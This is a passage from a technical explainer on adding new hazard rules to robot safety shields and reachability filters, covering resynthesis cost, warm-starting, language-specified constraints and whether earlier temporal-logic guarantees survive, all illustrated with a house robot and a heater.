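Forbidden squares describe a hazard only by its location. An engineer can also prepare rules about measurable properties, such as "if a surface within half a metre is hotter than 50 degrees, do not move closer to it". This rule covers heaters, irons, oven doors and hot pans without naming them, so the shield can apply it to an unfamiliar hot object using only the object's distance and temperature.

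Temporal logic modulo theories replaces atomic propositions with comparisons such as "temperature > 50". The "theory" is the mathematical system that gives the comparisons their meaning, for example the arithmetic of real numbers.

A temperature can take infinitely many values, but a finite controller can handle it because only finitely many cases affect the rules. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) gives an example in which the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the controller picks a whole number y. If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be at most x. Only these two cases of x matter, and the controller can satisfy both rules by always picking 2.

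The program finds the relevant cases before deployment, replaces the comparisons with ordinary propositions and passes the result to a standard synthesis tool. At run time, one component sorts the incoming number into its case, the synthesised controller decides which comparisons to make true, and a prepared function supplies a suitable output number. In the small example, sorting took 28 milliseconds on a laptop and the other two parts took under three microseconds each. Together they would fit comfortably within a 0.1-second step.

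The preparation took from 0.09 seconds for the smallest benchmark to 9,219 seconds (more than two and a half hours) for one with 19 variables and 36 comparisons. A new value requires almost no extra computation, but a new comparison requires repeating the preparation, so engineers have to choose the attributes and thresholds before deployment.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic to a simulated robot that finds its way without a map. The robot has 23 lidar readings, which are distances measured by laser in different directions. Two of its rules work the same way whatever the object is. One forbids a right turn if any reading is at or below its threshold, which is calculated from the robot's movements. The other forbids driving forward farther than the distance to the nearest object in the robot's path.

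To test the shield with a bad planner, the researchers cut off a trained controller's lidar. Without a shield, the robot collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero and raised the success rate from 22% to 40%, although in many of the other runs the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding a rule that stops the robot from repeating recent actions in the same place raised the success rate to 47%. The success rate reached 69% when the shield also chose the safe action closest to the one the controller had proposed. In these last two settings, about 1% of runs ended in a collision, which the researchers attributed to gaps between the lidar's beams.

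Kim and colleagues also give a good reason to check rules before deployment. They ran 500 episodes with each of several versions of the rule against repetition and counted the episodes in which the shield had no safe action to offer. One version had no such episodes, but a formal check found situations in which it would leave the robot without a safe action. Anyone who adds a rule to a running robot and relies on a few test drives could miss such a fault.

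The check assumes that the environment chooses every reading. A rule such as "never be within half a metre of a hot surface" would fail immediately, because the environment could place one next to the robot. Workable rules restrict the robot's next action in response to a reading, as the lidar rules do. Even with such a rule, one hot surface on the kitchen floor leaves a robot on the ramp with no permitted action. A check that included the ramp would show this before deployment. The engineers could then have the robot measure the kitchen floor from the doorway, before it starts down the ramp.

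Rules that compare a number with its own earlier value, such as "keep away from anything hotter than it was a step ago", belong to a class for which no algorithm is guaranteed to determine whether a shield exists. Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite some of these rules when the present state and the robot's action determine the next value, as they do for the robot's position but not for a heater's temperature. The rule "if it is hotter than 50 degrees now, stay back for the next ten steps" avoids the difficulty because each comparison involves only one moment.

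Attribute rules also need a way to measure the attributes. A thermal camera can measure a heater's temperature, but no common sensor measures sharpness. If a language model estimates sharpness from a picture, the shield is only as reliable as that estimate.

### A proof that covers unknown quantities

Engineers can prove that a single rule holds for every value an unknown quantity might take, instead of preparing many rules. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

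The main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. A train at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/2b to stop. The proof therefore shows that x + v²/2b ≤ e always holds, where x is the train's position. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the train could still stop in time after accelerating for a full control cycle.

In the adaptive version, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the weakest braking the train might have. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and can command braking of up to 1 metre per second squared. If it braked exactly as commanded, it would stop in 200 metres. If the engineers know only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7 metres per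 second squared, and the shield allows 286 metres for stopping. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it allows 215 metres.

Updating the bounds does not require resynthesis, because the proof already covers all their permitted values. Since the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system subtracts that chance from a total safety budget, for example one in a million, and stops updating the bounds if the remaining budget is too small.

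The rule that the train stops before e stays fixed. Feng and colleagues allow no adjustable bounds in the safety condition, because in their framework it cannot change as the system learns more. They also require that better knowledge never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. But a hazard label makes the kitchen floor unsafe, although it counted as safe until someone pointed out the heater.

The heater could still fit the scheme if the robot started from the worst case. Before deployment, engineers could verify a shield that keeps the robot a distance r from every unidentified object, with r starting at, say, two metres. Learning that only the front grille gets hot would reduce r, and learning that the object is an umbrella stand would reduce it to almost nothing. Like treating unclassified objects as obstacles, this would limit the robot's mobility. In a narrow hall, a new umbrella stand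 could block the robot until someone identified it.

### Rules that nobody prepared

Whether a prepared family covers the heater depends on what the person says about it.

| Rule about the heater | Forbidden squares | Attribute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep off it | Yes | Yes, if the robot measures temperature and distance |
| Keep off it while it is hot | Only by selecting new squares once it has heated up | Yes |
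| Spend no more than ten minutes beside it | No, because a position contains no history | Yes, if the engineers prepared a timer |
| Never carry cloth near it | Only by keeping the robot away altogether | Only if the load is a variable |

Preparation cannot cover the last rule if the model leaves out what the robot is carrying. The Dubins model records only position and heading, so a robot passing the heater with a towel is in the same state as one passing it empty-handed, and no choice of atomic safe sets can permit one and forbid the other. Attribute rules have the same problem if they cover temperature and distance but not the load. A proof like that of Feng and colleagues could likewise establish nothing about the load unless the model included it.

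Engineers could have included the load. A variable with two values, cloth or no cloth, doubles the number of states and turns the 400 forbidden squares into 800 combinations of square and load. But many other things might matter, such as whether the robot is wet, a child is in the room or a cable lies across the floor. Ten such yes-or-no variables multiply the number of states by 1,024. Engineers must choose which ones to include before they know what people will bring into the house.

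The prepared family of shields can still be useful when it lacks the right rule. As soon as someone says "never carry cloth near the heater", the runtime can select the squares around the heater and use a prepared shield as a stopgap to keep the robot away from them, with or without cloth. Meanwhile, a synthesis program can add the robot's load to the model and compute a shield for the actual rule. If the robot is in the stopgap's winning region when the new shield is ready, it is also in the new shield's winning region, because a robot that can stay away from the heater forever can also avoid carrying cloth near it. Switching to the new shield is therefore safe, but the earlier switch to the stopgap is safe only if the robot is not already on the ramp.

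## Putting the new constraint in the motion controller instead

The five-place map of the house has no distances in it, so a shield on that map can enforce "keep away from the heater" only by keeping the robot out of the whole kitchen. Some researchers therefore leave the automaton and its propositions unchanged and handle the new hazard in the controller for the robot's continuous motion.

A safety filter checks speed and steering commands, much as a shield checks moves between places. It passes on the planner's command while the robot can still stay safe, and otherwise substitutes its own. Engineers supply a model of the robot's motion and a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter. Accounting for the heater means adding one region to the failure set, such as every position within half a metre of it, without defining a proposition or extending an automaton. If the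 heater is clear of the foot of the ramp, the robot can still roll down and work in the rest of the kitchen.

This approach also suits hazards that are hard to put into symbols. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that earlier work limited temporal-logic constraints to predicates hand-designed by engineers from exact state variables. Such a predicate would be hard to write for spilled coffee, but a region on the floor can surround the spill.

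### Finding the states where it is too late

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a robot can no longer avoid the failure set. Suppose a cart on a straight track can brake at 1 unit per second squared. At a speed of 2 units per second, it needs 2 units to stop. If it is heading for a forbidden stretch of track 1 unit away, it is still outside that stretch but can no longer stop in time.

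The method gives each state a value, which is the smallest distance to the failure set that the robot will ever have with the best possible steering and the worst possible disturbances. Distances inside the failure set are negative. The cart's value is 3 if it starts 5 units away and −1 if it starts 1 unit away. The states with positive values form the safe set, the continuous counterpart of the winning region.

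To compute the values, a program lays a grid over the states and starts with each state's current distance to the failure set. It then works backwards in small time steps, setting each state's value to the lower of its current distance and the best value the robot can guarantee one step later against the worst disturbance. The program stops when the values no longer change. At run time, the filter lets the planner act freely inside the safe set and takes over at the edge with the action that raises the value most.

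### Starting from the earlier solution

The full calculation is slow, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), it took between 21 and 52 seconds on average for a simulated vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. Warm-starting shortens the calculation by starting from the values already computed for the old failure set.

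In the house, starting from the old winning region gives the right answer when someone adds the heater rule, because the synthesis program only has to remove places. If someone then takes the heater away and the program starts from the hall and the doorway, it can never add the ramp and the kitchen floor back, so the robot stays safe but is confined unnecessarily.

*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for continuous motion. If the failure set has grown, a warm-started calculation converges to the exact answer. If it has shrunk, the answer is guaranteed only to be conservative. In practice the answer was still almost always exact, because continuous values can rise as well as fall.

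Adding a hazard therefore favours the accuracy of warm-starting, but not necessarily its speed. When Herbert and colleagues enlarged the failure set in a small example like the cart, warm-starting took 6.0 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the standard calculation. The values also start too high and then decrease, so stopping before the calculation converges can still understate the danger.

Bajcsy and colleagues achieved much faster updates, of about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, by recomputing values only around the part of the map that had changed. Like Corsi and colleagues' vehicle, their robot treats everything it has not yet seen as an obstacle, so the old safe set stays valid during an update. A hazard label closes space that the robot had counted as free, so the old safe set is no longer valid while the update runs.

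### From a sentence to a region on the floor

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that takes a new constraint from a person and updates a reachability filter while the robot drives. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a mapping program records walls and furniture as the first failure set, and the reachability program computes the values for it.
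2. While the robot is driving, a person types or says something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".
3. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image.
4. The system uses the camera's depth readings to project the box on to the floor, leaving out pixels too far from the robot. It adds the resulting region to the failure set.
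5. The reachability program updates the values, starting from the old ones, while the robot keeps moving.
6. The filter switches to the new values.

The researchers tested this in two simulated homes, where the robot had to keep off a workout area in one and an expensive rug in the other. Both are almost flat, so a mapping program cannot tell them from free floor. Without the language input, the robot drove over them even with a filter. When the planner received the new regions but had no filter, the robot hit an obstacle in the first home and crossed the rug in the second. The robot avoided everything it had to only when it had both the filter and the new regions.

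The filter overrode the planner 24% of the time in the first home and 62% in the second. On a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, the filter kept the robot out of a taped-off area, and the robot reached the goal in 26.2 seconds. With the planner using only the map, the robot crossed the tape and took 17.6 seconds. The results are a yes or no for each method in each scene, so they show that the process works but not how often it fails.

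Another test varied when the instruction was given. The filter kept the robot off the workout area when the instruction came after 6 or 9 seconds. At 12 seconds it was too late to avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer the robot out as fast as possible. Updating the values took 3 seconds, in which the simulated robot could travel 3 metres at top speed. Until the update finishes, the robot can violate the new constraint, as it can while waiting for a new shield.

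After the update, the guarantee holds if the robot is in the new safe set, the region is in the right place and the hazard does not move. The system only adds regions to the failure set, so if someone carried the heater into the hall, the robot would avoid both the heater's old and new locations.

Keeping the old shield alongside the filter can recreate the dead end on the ramp. If the heater blocks the foot of the ramp and the filter's failure set leaves out the stairs, the filter lets the robot on to the ramp because it treats the stair head as a way off, but the shield blocks the stair head. The engineers can avoid this dead end by adding the stairs to the failure set, so that one calculation covers both hazards. The motion model must then also show that the robot cannot stop on the ramp.

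### Setting the hazard with a picture

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids updating the filter at run time by training one filter in advance for many hazards. The filter runs on a world model, a neural network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera image will change when the robot acts. It also takes a second image as input, which shows the outcome to avoid. During training, any image in the data can serve as this second image. At run time the user supplies one, and the filter needs no further computation to adapt.

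The filter was tested on a Franka robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. The user's picture showed chocolates in the forbidden area. The filter also recognised a forbidden area between two others, which all three filters trained for fixed areas missed.

In a simulated driving task where the researchers could compute the correct safe set, the filter's own controller kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs that started in that set, whereas an exact one would have done so in all of them. A statistical calibration limits how often the filter's similarity measure misses a state that the user would count as a failure, but it does not cover errors in the learned values. The filter also adapts only to images seen in the world model's training. If the training data contained no heater, the filter could not handle a photograph of one.

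### Adjusting a planned motion with a score

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic for the task and a separate method for constraints added later. The propositions are fixed at training time. One network, trained on demonstrations, proposes several short action sequences. Another predicts which propositions each sequence will lead to, and an automaton for the task picks the sequence that makes the most progress. A user can therefore request a new task at run time if its formula uses the original propositions.

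A constraint outside the vocabulary, such as a region to avoid, becomes a robustness score, which measures by how much a motion satisfies a rule. For "stay out of this circle", the score can be the smallest gap between the path and the circle, negative if the path goes inside. A learned model predicts where the chosen actions will take the robot, and the program adjusts the actions in the direction that raises the score.

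On a simulated robot arm, the researchers measured how often a run completed the task and also obeyed the added constraint:

| Task | Added constraint | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a switch | Avoid a region | 42% | 98% |
| Move a sliding door | Hold the gripper at a set angle | 0% | 82% |
| Close a drawer | Keep the gripper open | 0% | 98% |

They also ran tasks with added safety constraints on a real UR5e arm, which poured from a box of crackers.

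The adjustment does not guarantee that the robot will satisfy the new constraint. It may raise the score without making it positive, and the learned model's prediction may be wrong. Zoellner and colleagues state that their controller is not guaranteed to satisfy every specification, because it looks ahead only to the next change in the propositions. The adjustment also computes no safe set and looks only a short way ahead, so a robot at the doorway could get a good score for entering the ramp if the prediction ended before the robot reached the heater.

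### Which rules fit in a region

| Hazard rule | Does a region of robot positions express it? | What else the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay half a metre away from the heater | Yes | Nothing |
| Approach the heater slowly | Yes, with a limit on the speed of approach | Nothing |
| Never carry cloth near the heater | Only while the robot is carrying cloth | The identity of the load |
| After touching the heater, do not touch fabric until washed | No | A record of the touch, and detectors for touching and washing |
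| Spend no more than ten minutes beside the heater | No | A clock |

Rules that concern only the robot's own position and speed can move to the motion controller without any loss, and it can enforce them more precisely than the five-place map allows. The other rules depend on information that a position does not contain.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses forbidden regions to enforce rules that depend on what the robot is holding. Its robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. For each object in the scene, the program asks a language model which positions of the held object relative to it would be unsafe. The answer "above the laptop" becomes a forbidden column of space that extends from the laptop up beyond the arm's reach.

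A filter based on control barrier functions then adjusts the arm's motion 45 times a second. Each region has a function h that is zero at its edge and positive outside. In one demonstration, the filter let h fall by at most h² per second, so the arm slowed down as it came closer. Extra caution cut this limit to a quarter. At h = 0.5, the limit is 0.25 per second normally and 0.0625 with extra caution. The language model usually decides where to apply extra caution, but here the researchers switched it on by hand. The filter needs no backward calculation because standing still always satisfies the limit and the arm is assumed to be able to stop at any moment, which is not true of a robot on the ramp.

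The researchers recorded 40 trajectories for each method, with a person steering the arm. When the arm carried a cup of water in a scene with a laptop and books, it broke a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter and in 42% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it broke none in any scene. However, the full filter only penalizes tilting the cup, to make the calculation less likely to end without a solution, so the arm may still tilt it.

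"Never carry cloth near the heater" would work in the same way, with a region around the heater that exists only while the robot holds cloth. But the filter's guarantee applies only to a robot that starts outside the region, so it would not cover a robot that picks up a towel right beside the heater. A shield whose model included the load would forbid picking up the towel there. A rule about two objects the robot might push, such as a heater and a clothes rack, would also need both objects' positions among the state variables.

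Rules with memory are harder still. For the rule about fabric, the engineer could add a yes-or-no variable, *touched*, for whether the robot has touched the heater, and compute one set of values for each case, with fabric in the failure set only when *touched* is true. A program would have to compute both sets of values together. Otherwise the filter might let a robot between the heater and a curtain brush against the heater, even if it could only get out by touching the curtain.

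With the variable *touched*, the filter contains an automaton. The variable is the automaton's state, and the detectors for touching the heater and for washing are two new atomic propositions. The engineer has to do the same work as in a vocabulary extension, but inside the motion controller.

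## How long resynthesis takes

Corsi and colleagues prepare shields in advance because they think a moving robot cannot wait for a new one. The motion controller has a similar delay, as Santos and colleagues' filter needed 3 seconds to incorporate a new region. For a shield built from an automaton and an abstraction, the delay depends on what the new rule is about. A rule about a stationary heater adds almost no synthesis time, while a rule about two pets that wander through the house could add half an hour or much more. A new rule can enlarge the alphabet, the automaton and the model, and growth of the model usually adds the most time.

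### Twice as many letters

At each step the automaton reads one subset of the propositions, called a letter. Twelve propositions give 4,096 letters, and adding a thirteenth gives 8,192. A table with one row per letter would double in memory with each new proposition, and at 30 propositions it would have more than a billion rows.

Synthesis tools can avoid the table by storing a condition for each transition. The automaton for "always not *heater*" has two transitions out of its initial state, with the conditions "not *heater*" and "*heater*". With 13 propositions, each condition covers 4,096 letters, but the program never lists them. Tools commonly store such conditions as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests with identical parts merged and tests that don't affect the answer left out. The diagram for "not *heater*" contains one test, however many propositions the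 vocabulary has. The diagram for "not *stairs*" also contains one test, and adding *heater* to the vocabulary doesn't change it.

Some conditions still need very large diagrams, and the size can depend heavily on the order of the tests. "Always not" hazard rules are among the easiest conditions. The map also limits how many letters can occur, since each place carries only one label at a time.

The doubling can matter more in GR(1) synthesis. Tumova and colleagues explain that this method uses formulas, rather than an explicit model of the robot, to describe what the robot and its environment can do. Each proposition is then a variable of the game, so *heater* could be true or false in every situation the other variables describe. For a heater that stays in the kitchen, the engineer can rule out the extra combinations by adding the formula "always, *heater* exactly when *kitchen*".

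### What the automaton has to remember

The automaton for "always not *stairs*" has one live state, in which the robot has not yet broken the rule, and one rejecting state. Adding "always not *heater*" leaves the combined automaton with one live state, because it only has to record that the robot has broken neither rule. The program can merge the rejecting states, so twenty rules of this form still need only two states.

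Resynthesis takes longer for a rule with memory because its automaton needs more live states. "After touching the heater, do not touch fabric until washed" needs two, one for before the touch and one for after. "Spend no more than ten minutes beside the heater" needs a counter. If the robot takes a step every 0.1 seconds, ten minutes is 6,000 steps, so the automaton needs 6,001 live states. When both rules are in force, the program may have to track all 12,002 combinations of their states.

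The engineer can often shrink such a counter. With a clock signal that ticks once a minute, about ten live states are enough for the ten-minute rule, but the robot sometimes has to leave up to a minute early.

### Why the worst case predicts little

Synthesis for full linear temporal logic has a worst-case cost that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Much of this cost comes from the automaton built from the formula. According to Tumova and colleagues, the usual translation can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, though in practice it is normally much smaller. A game against an unpredictable environment generally needs a deterministic automaton, one that never has a choice of next state, and for some formulas this adds a second exponential. GR(1) avoids building that automaton, and its cost is polynomial in the number of states of the game, but that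 number can double with each proposition.

These bounds describe the hardest formula of a given length, so they are a poor guide to the difference between one formula and a slightly longer one. Joining "always not *heater*" to a specification adds the four symbols "and", "always", "not" and *heater*. If the bound were 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, those symbols would raise it to its sixteenth power, even though the automaton gains no live states.

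### Counting the states of the game

For a safety specification, the program can solve the game in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) builds on this known result. One way to reach this speed is to keep a count of each place's remaining safe moves. When a place's count reaches zero, the program removes that place, follows the moves that lead into it backwards, and lowers the counts of the places they come from.

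The house has nine moves, including staying put where that is possible. With the heater in the kitchen, the kitchen floor and the stair head drop out immediately. Their removal lowers the ramp's count from two to zero, so the ramp drops out too. That lowers the doorway's count from two to one, and the calculation ends. The program has followed five of the nine moves, once each.

The calculation needs to visit each move at most once, so the time it takes depends on the size of the model. If the model divides the house into 400 squares and the robot either carries cloth or doesn't, there are 800 states. A fixed heater adds none, because its position is the same in all of them. A pet that can be on any square multiplies the number of states by 400, and a second pet multiplies it by 400 again.

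| What the model tracks | States | Transitions, at most | Time at ten million transitions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's square and load, with a fixed heater | 800 | 4,000 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| The same and one pet | 320,000 | 8 million | 0.8 seconds |
| The same and two pets | 128 million | 16 billion | 27 minutes |

In the table, the robot and each pet can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares at each step. The table leaves out picking up and putting down the cloth. The speed of ten million transitions a second is an assumption for illustration.

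The size of the game also grows in proportion to the number of live states in the automaton. With the fixed heater, the game has 1,600 states under the rule about touching fabric and about 4.8 million under the ten-minute rule, which has 6,001 live states. The ten-minute rule adds more states than a pet does.

The model can treat the heater as fixed only if nobody moves it. If the rule has to hold while someone carries the heater, its position becomes a variable, and the model has 320,000 states even without a pet. An engineer can keep the smaller model and recompute the shield each time the heater moves, but the proof then stops applying whenever somebody picks the heater up.

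Two simplifications reduce the number of states needed to include the pets. If the rule treats both pets alike, the program doesn't need to distinguish them, and the number of states falls to about 64 million. If a pet never leaves a kitchen of 80 squares, a model with only that pet needs 64,000 states instead of 320,000, but the guarantee then holds only while the kitchen door stays shut.

*Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (2012) proposes starting with a small model that treats most moving agents as stationary, each in its most likely position. The program computes a policy for this model, then adds those agents' full models one at a time, improving the policy each time. This gives the robot a usable policy early on, which suits the paper's aim of making success as probable as possible. The method is less suited to a shield, because a model in which the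 cat never moves is not a valid abstraction, so the early versions would guarantee nothing if the cat moved.

### Solving only what has changed

Because the calculation works backward, a small addition to a large model can also take little computation. Suppose the program has kept its counts from the old shield, and the model already includes one pet. A heater on one square directly removes 800 of the 320,000 states, one for each combination of load and pet position. About 25 moves lead into each, so the program follows about 20,000 of the 8 million moves, plus those into any states that are removed as a result.

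If the old model did not record the load, every old state splits into two. Both new states can inherit the old result, because carrying cloth does not affect whether the robot can avoid the stairs. The program can then start from those results.

Anand and colleagues extend this kind of reuse to specifications that also contain goals. A conventional solver returns one winning strategy. Their program returns a strategy template, which describes many winning strategies at once by placing conditions on individual moves:

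- The robot must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- A live group is a set of moves. If the robot keeps visiting the places where these moves start, it must keep making at least one of them.

For "always not *stairs*", the template lists only unsafe moves and is equivalent to the old shield. If the robot must also keep returning to a charger in the hall, the template includes a live group of the moves into the hall.

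When a new objective arrives, the program solves it on the part of the game that the old solution still allows and combines the new template with the old one. With the heater in the kitchen, this leaves the hall and the doorway, the same places as solving from scratch would. The program also checks for conflicts, such as a place where the combined template permits every remaining move only finitely often. If it finds one, it changes the objectives so that the robot must eventually stop visiting that place, and solves them again. The heater causes no such conflict. The robot can still go from the doorway to the hall, so the part of the template for the charger stays in use.

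In its developers' tests on 1,400 benchmark games, the tool PeSTel was faster than an established solver for games with several objectives in over 90% of cases, even when all objectives were present from the start. When the objectives came one at a time, it did much better than the other solver as their number grew. The method can miss solutions that exist, but it found the whole winning region in all 1,400 games.

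Templates save more time on goals than on hazard rules. For a game in which the robot must keep returning to some place, the worst-case time in the paper is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. In the 800-state model this product is 3.2 million, compared with 4,000 transitions for a safety rule alone. Solving a hazard rule from scratch therefore takes little computation, and the template mainly saves the program from solving the robot's goals again.

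The method also assumes that the game graph stays the same and that new objectives refer to sets of its existing states. It can therefore handle "keep off these nine squares", but it can handle "never carry cloth near the heater" only if the model already records what the robot is carrying.

### Templates as shields

*Follow the STARs* (2025), by Anand, Nayak and colleagues, turns these templates into shields called Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, or STARs. The shields work with planners that assign a probability to each action. The shield sets the probability of an unsafe move to zero. It lowers the probability of a co-live move each time the robot makes that move, and raises the probabilities of the moves in a live group each time the robot passes up the group. An enforcement parameter controls how strongly the shield lowers and raises these probabilities, and the user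 can change it while the robot is running.

The system also accepts new rules while running. In one of the test environments, a simulated factory floor, the user can place walls through a graphical interface. The program turns each wall into a safety objective and recomputes the shield online. A person could fence off a heater this way, but they would have to draw the fence themselves. The merging works as described above, and the correctness proof covers the merged shield only if the robot is in the combined winning region when the update happens.

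The factory experiments use small square grids, from 5 to 13 squares a side. They measure how the enforcement parameter affects the robot's visits to a target region and the reward it collects, so they don't show how quickly the shield incorporates a new wall.

The conference version, *Follow the STARs* by Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), reports computation times for larger models from Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook soup together. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Synthesis at the million-state scale took about an hour, which the paper describes as a one-time computation before deployment.

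This is far slower than the times in the table above suggest. The tool is a Python prototype, the graphs list every state and action without simplification, and the task contains a recurring goal, which is harder to solve than a safety rule. But this time was measured, whereas the table's times rest on an assumed speed. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of states, such a tool would take roughly ten to twenty minutes on the model with one pet and more than two days on the model with two pets.

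Using a coarser model is one way to shorten resynthesis. For a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables, Anand and colleagues built the shield on a grid of 60 by 60 cells and assumed that each action moves the lander by exactly one cell. In 200 simulated landings, the lander reached the pad 87% of the time with this shield, 31% with a shield that enforced only safety rules, and 10.5% with no shield. These results are good for such a crude model, but the grid leaves out most of what the lander can do, so the researchers do not claim a proof. A similar grid could serve as a quick stopgap for the robot, but it would not replace a shield that must provide guarantees.

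### When the robot moves differently

If the abstraction also has to change, resynthesis includes updating it as well as solving the game. Corsi and colleagues' program took two to ten minutes to divide their simulated vehicle's positions and headings into cells and compute where each action leads.

The heater doesn't change how the robot moves, so the program only has to relabel some cells. But a spilled drink makes the floor slippery, so the robot may end up in cells it could not reach before.

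*Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment* (Bai, Mallik and colleagues, 2019) deals with changes of the second sort. Its model includes a limit on how far disturbances can push the robot off course, and this limit can differ from place to place. When the limit changes in one region, the program queues all actions that start in or next to that region and recalculates where they lead. If a path passes through the region, the program adds the neighbouring cells to the queue. It has to check the whole path because a fast robot can enter and leave the region between two time steps. The work grows with the size of the changed region and the speed of the robot, not with the size of the house.

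In their example, a simulated vehicle crosses a building with two rooms and two corridors and discovers on the way that the disturbances are larger than it had assumed:

| Where the disturbance grew | Local update | Full recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| The second room | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| One of the corridors | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds |

After the second update, the corridor was impassable, and the new controller sent the vehicle through the other corridor. The times cover only the abstraction, and solving the game takes additional time. The researchers also report significant savings for a vehicle model with five state variables and a quadrotor model with twelve.

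Other methods save time by postponing part of the calculation, but whether this is safe depends on how the model is changing. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) describes a robot that learns its own dynamics from data and updates transitions only where new data have reduced the uncertainty enough to justify the computation. Skipping an update is harmless there because the old transitions are merely too cautious. After a spill, the old transitions are too optimistic, so a shield that skipped the update could let the robot slide into the heater.

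*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) also uses an abstraction that becomes less cautious as data come in. It starts each new solution of the game from the previous one, which helps most when the data affect a small part of the model. The same warning about spills applies.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that saves work regardless of the direction of the change. The method uses grids of different coarseness and computes a region's transitions at a given coarseness only when the synthesis program needs to explore that region. Such a program could use fine cells around the heater, where half a metre matters, and coarse ones in the rest of the house.

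### A time budget for the heater

Synthesis is one of several steps between noticing the heater and having a new shield running. The table gives times for the whole extension. Only the times for updating the model come from a published experiment. The game times are calculated above, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Step | When it goes well | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard label | 3 seconds for a person to say "That gets hot, keep away from it" | Minutes or hours until somebody notices the heater |
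| Detector | About 1 second, if a general vision model already recognises heaters | Hours or days to collect pictures and train one |
| Hazard rule | 1 second to fill in a ready-made "always not" formula | Minutes, if an expert has to check the formula |
| Updating the model | Almost nothing if only labels change | 0.5 to 2 seconds for a local change of motion, as Bai and colleagues measured |
| Solving the game | Under a millisecond for 800 states | 27 minutes or much more with two pets |
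| Handover | One control step of 0.1 seconds | Indefinite, if the robot is outside the new winning region |

In the good case the total is about five seconds, and getting the label takes more than half of it. Solving the game a hundred times faster would save less than a millisecond. If nobody is in the room, the wait for a label is longer than everything else. A language model that looked at the camera image could shorten that wait to a few seconds. The detector's reliability would then matter most, because a robot that cannot reliably recognise a heater gains nothing from having the rule early.

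Synthesis takes most of the time only for some kinds of rule, such as rules about things that move by themselves, rules with long counters, and rules that force the program to rebuild a large part of a continuous model. An engineer can usually recognize these rules from their wording. For example, "keep away from the heater" is quick to synthesize, but "never come between the cat and her kittens" is slower because it depends on the positions of several animals.

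Whether five seconds is soon enough depends on where the robot is. If it is three metres from the top of the ramp and drives at half a metre per second, it reaches the ramp after six seconds, about one second after the new shield is ready. If the person hesitates for two seconds before speaking, the robot is already on the ramp when the shield is ready.

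## Whether earlier guarantees still hold

The house robot came with a proof that it would never reach the top of the stairs, whatever its planner chose. That proof covered the original shield, but adding propositions replaces that shield with one computed from a longer specification. The proof may also no longer apply if an engineer leaves the automaton unchanged and handles the heater with a filter in the motion controller, because the filter changes which commands reach the motors. In both cases, the old guarantee still holds under three conditions, because of a simple fact about temporal logic.

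### Deleting the new symbol from a run

A run is the sequence of sets that the labelling function produces. If the robot drives from the hall to the kitchen and stops beside the heater, the run with *heater* in the vocabulary is {*hall*}, {*doorway*}, {*ramp*}, {*kitchen*, *heater*}, with the last set repeating. Deleting *heater* from every set gives {*hall*}, {*doorway*}, {*ramp*}, {*kitchen*}, again with the last set repeating. A formula that does not mention *heater* is true of the first run exactly when it is true of the second.

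The proof goes through the pieces from which every formula is built, using the definitions that Tumova and colleagues give.

- A single proposition such as *stairs* is true at a step if it belongs to the set at that step. Deleting *heater* neither adds *stairs* to a set nor removes it.
- "Not p" is true at a step exactly when p is false there. If the deletion leaves p as it was at every step, it also leaves "not p" as it was. The same goes for "p and q".
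- For "next p", the deletion changes what the sets contain but not how many there are or their order, so "one step later" still picks out the same step.
- For "p until q", q is true at the same steps in both runs, and so is p.

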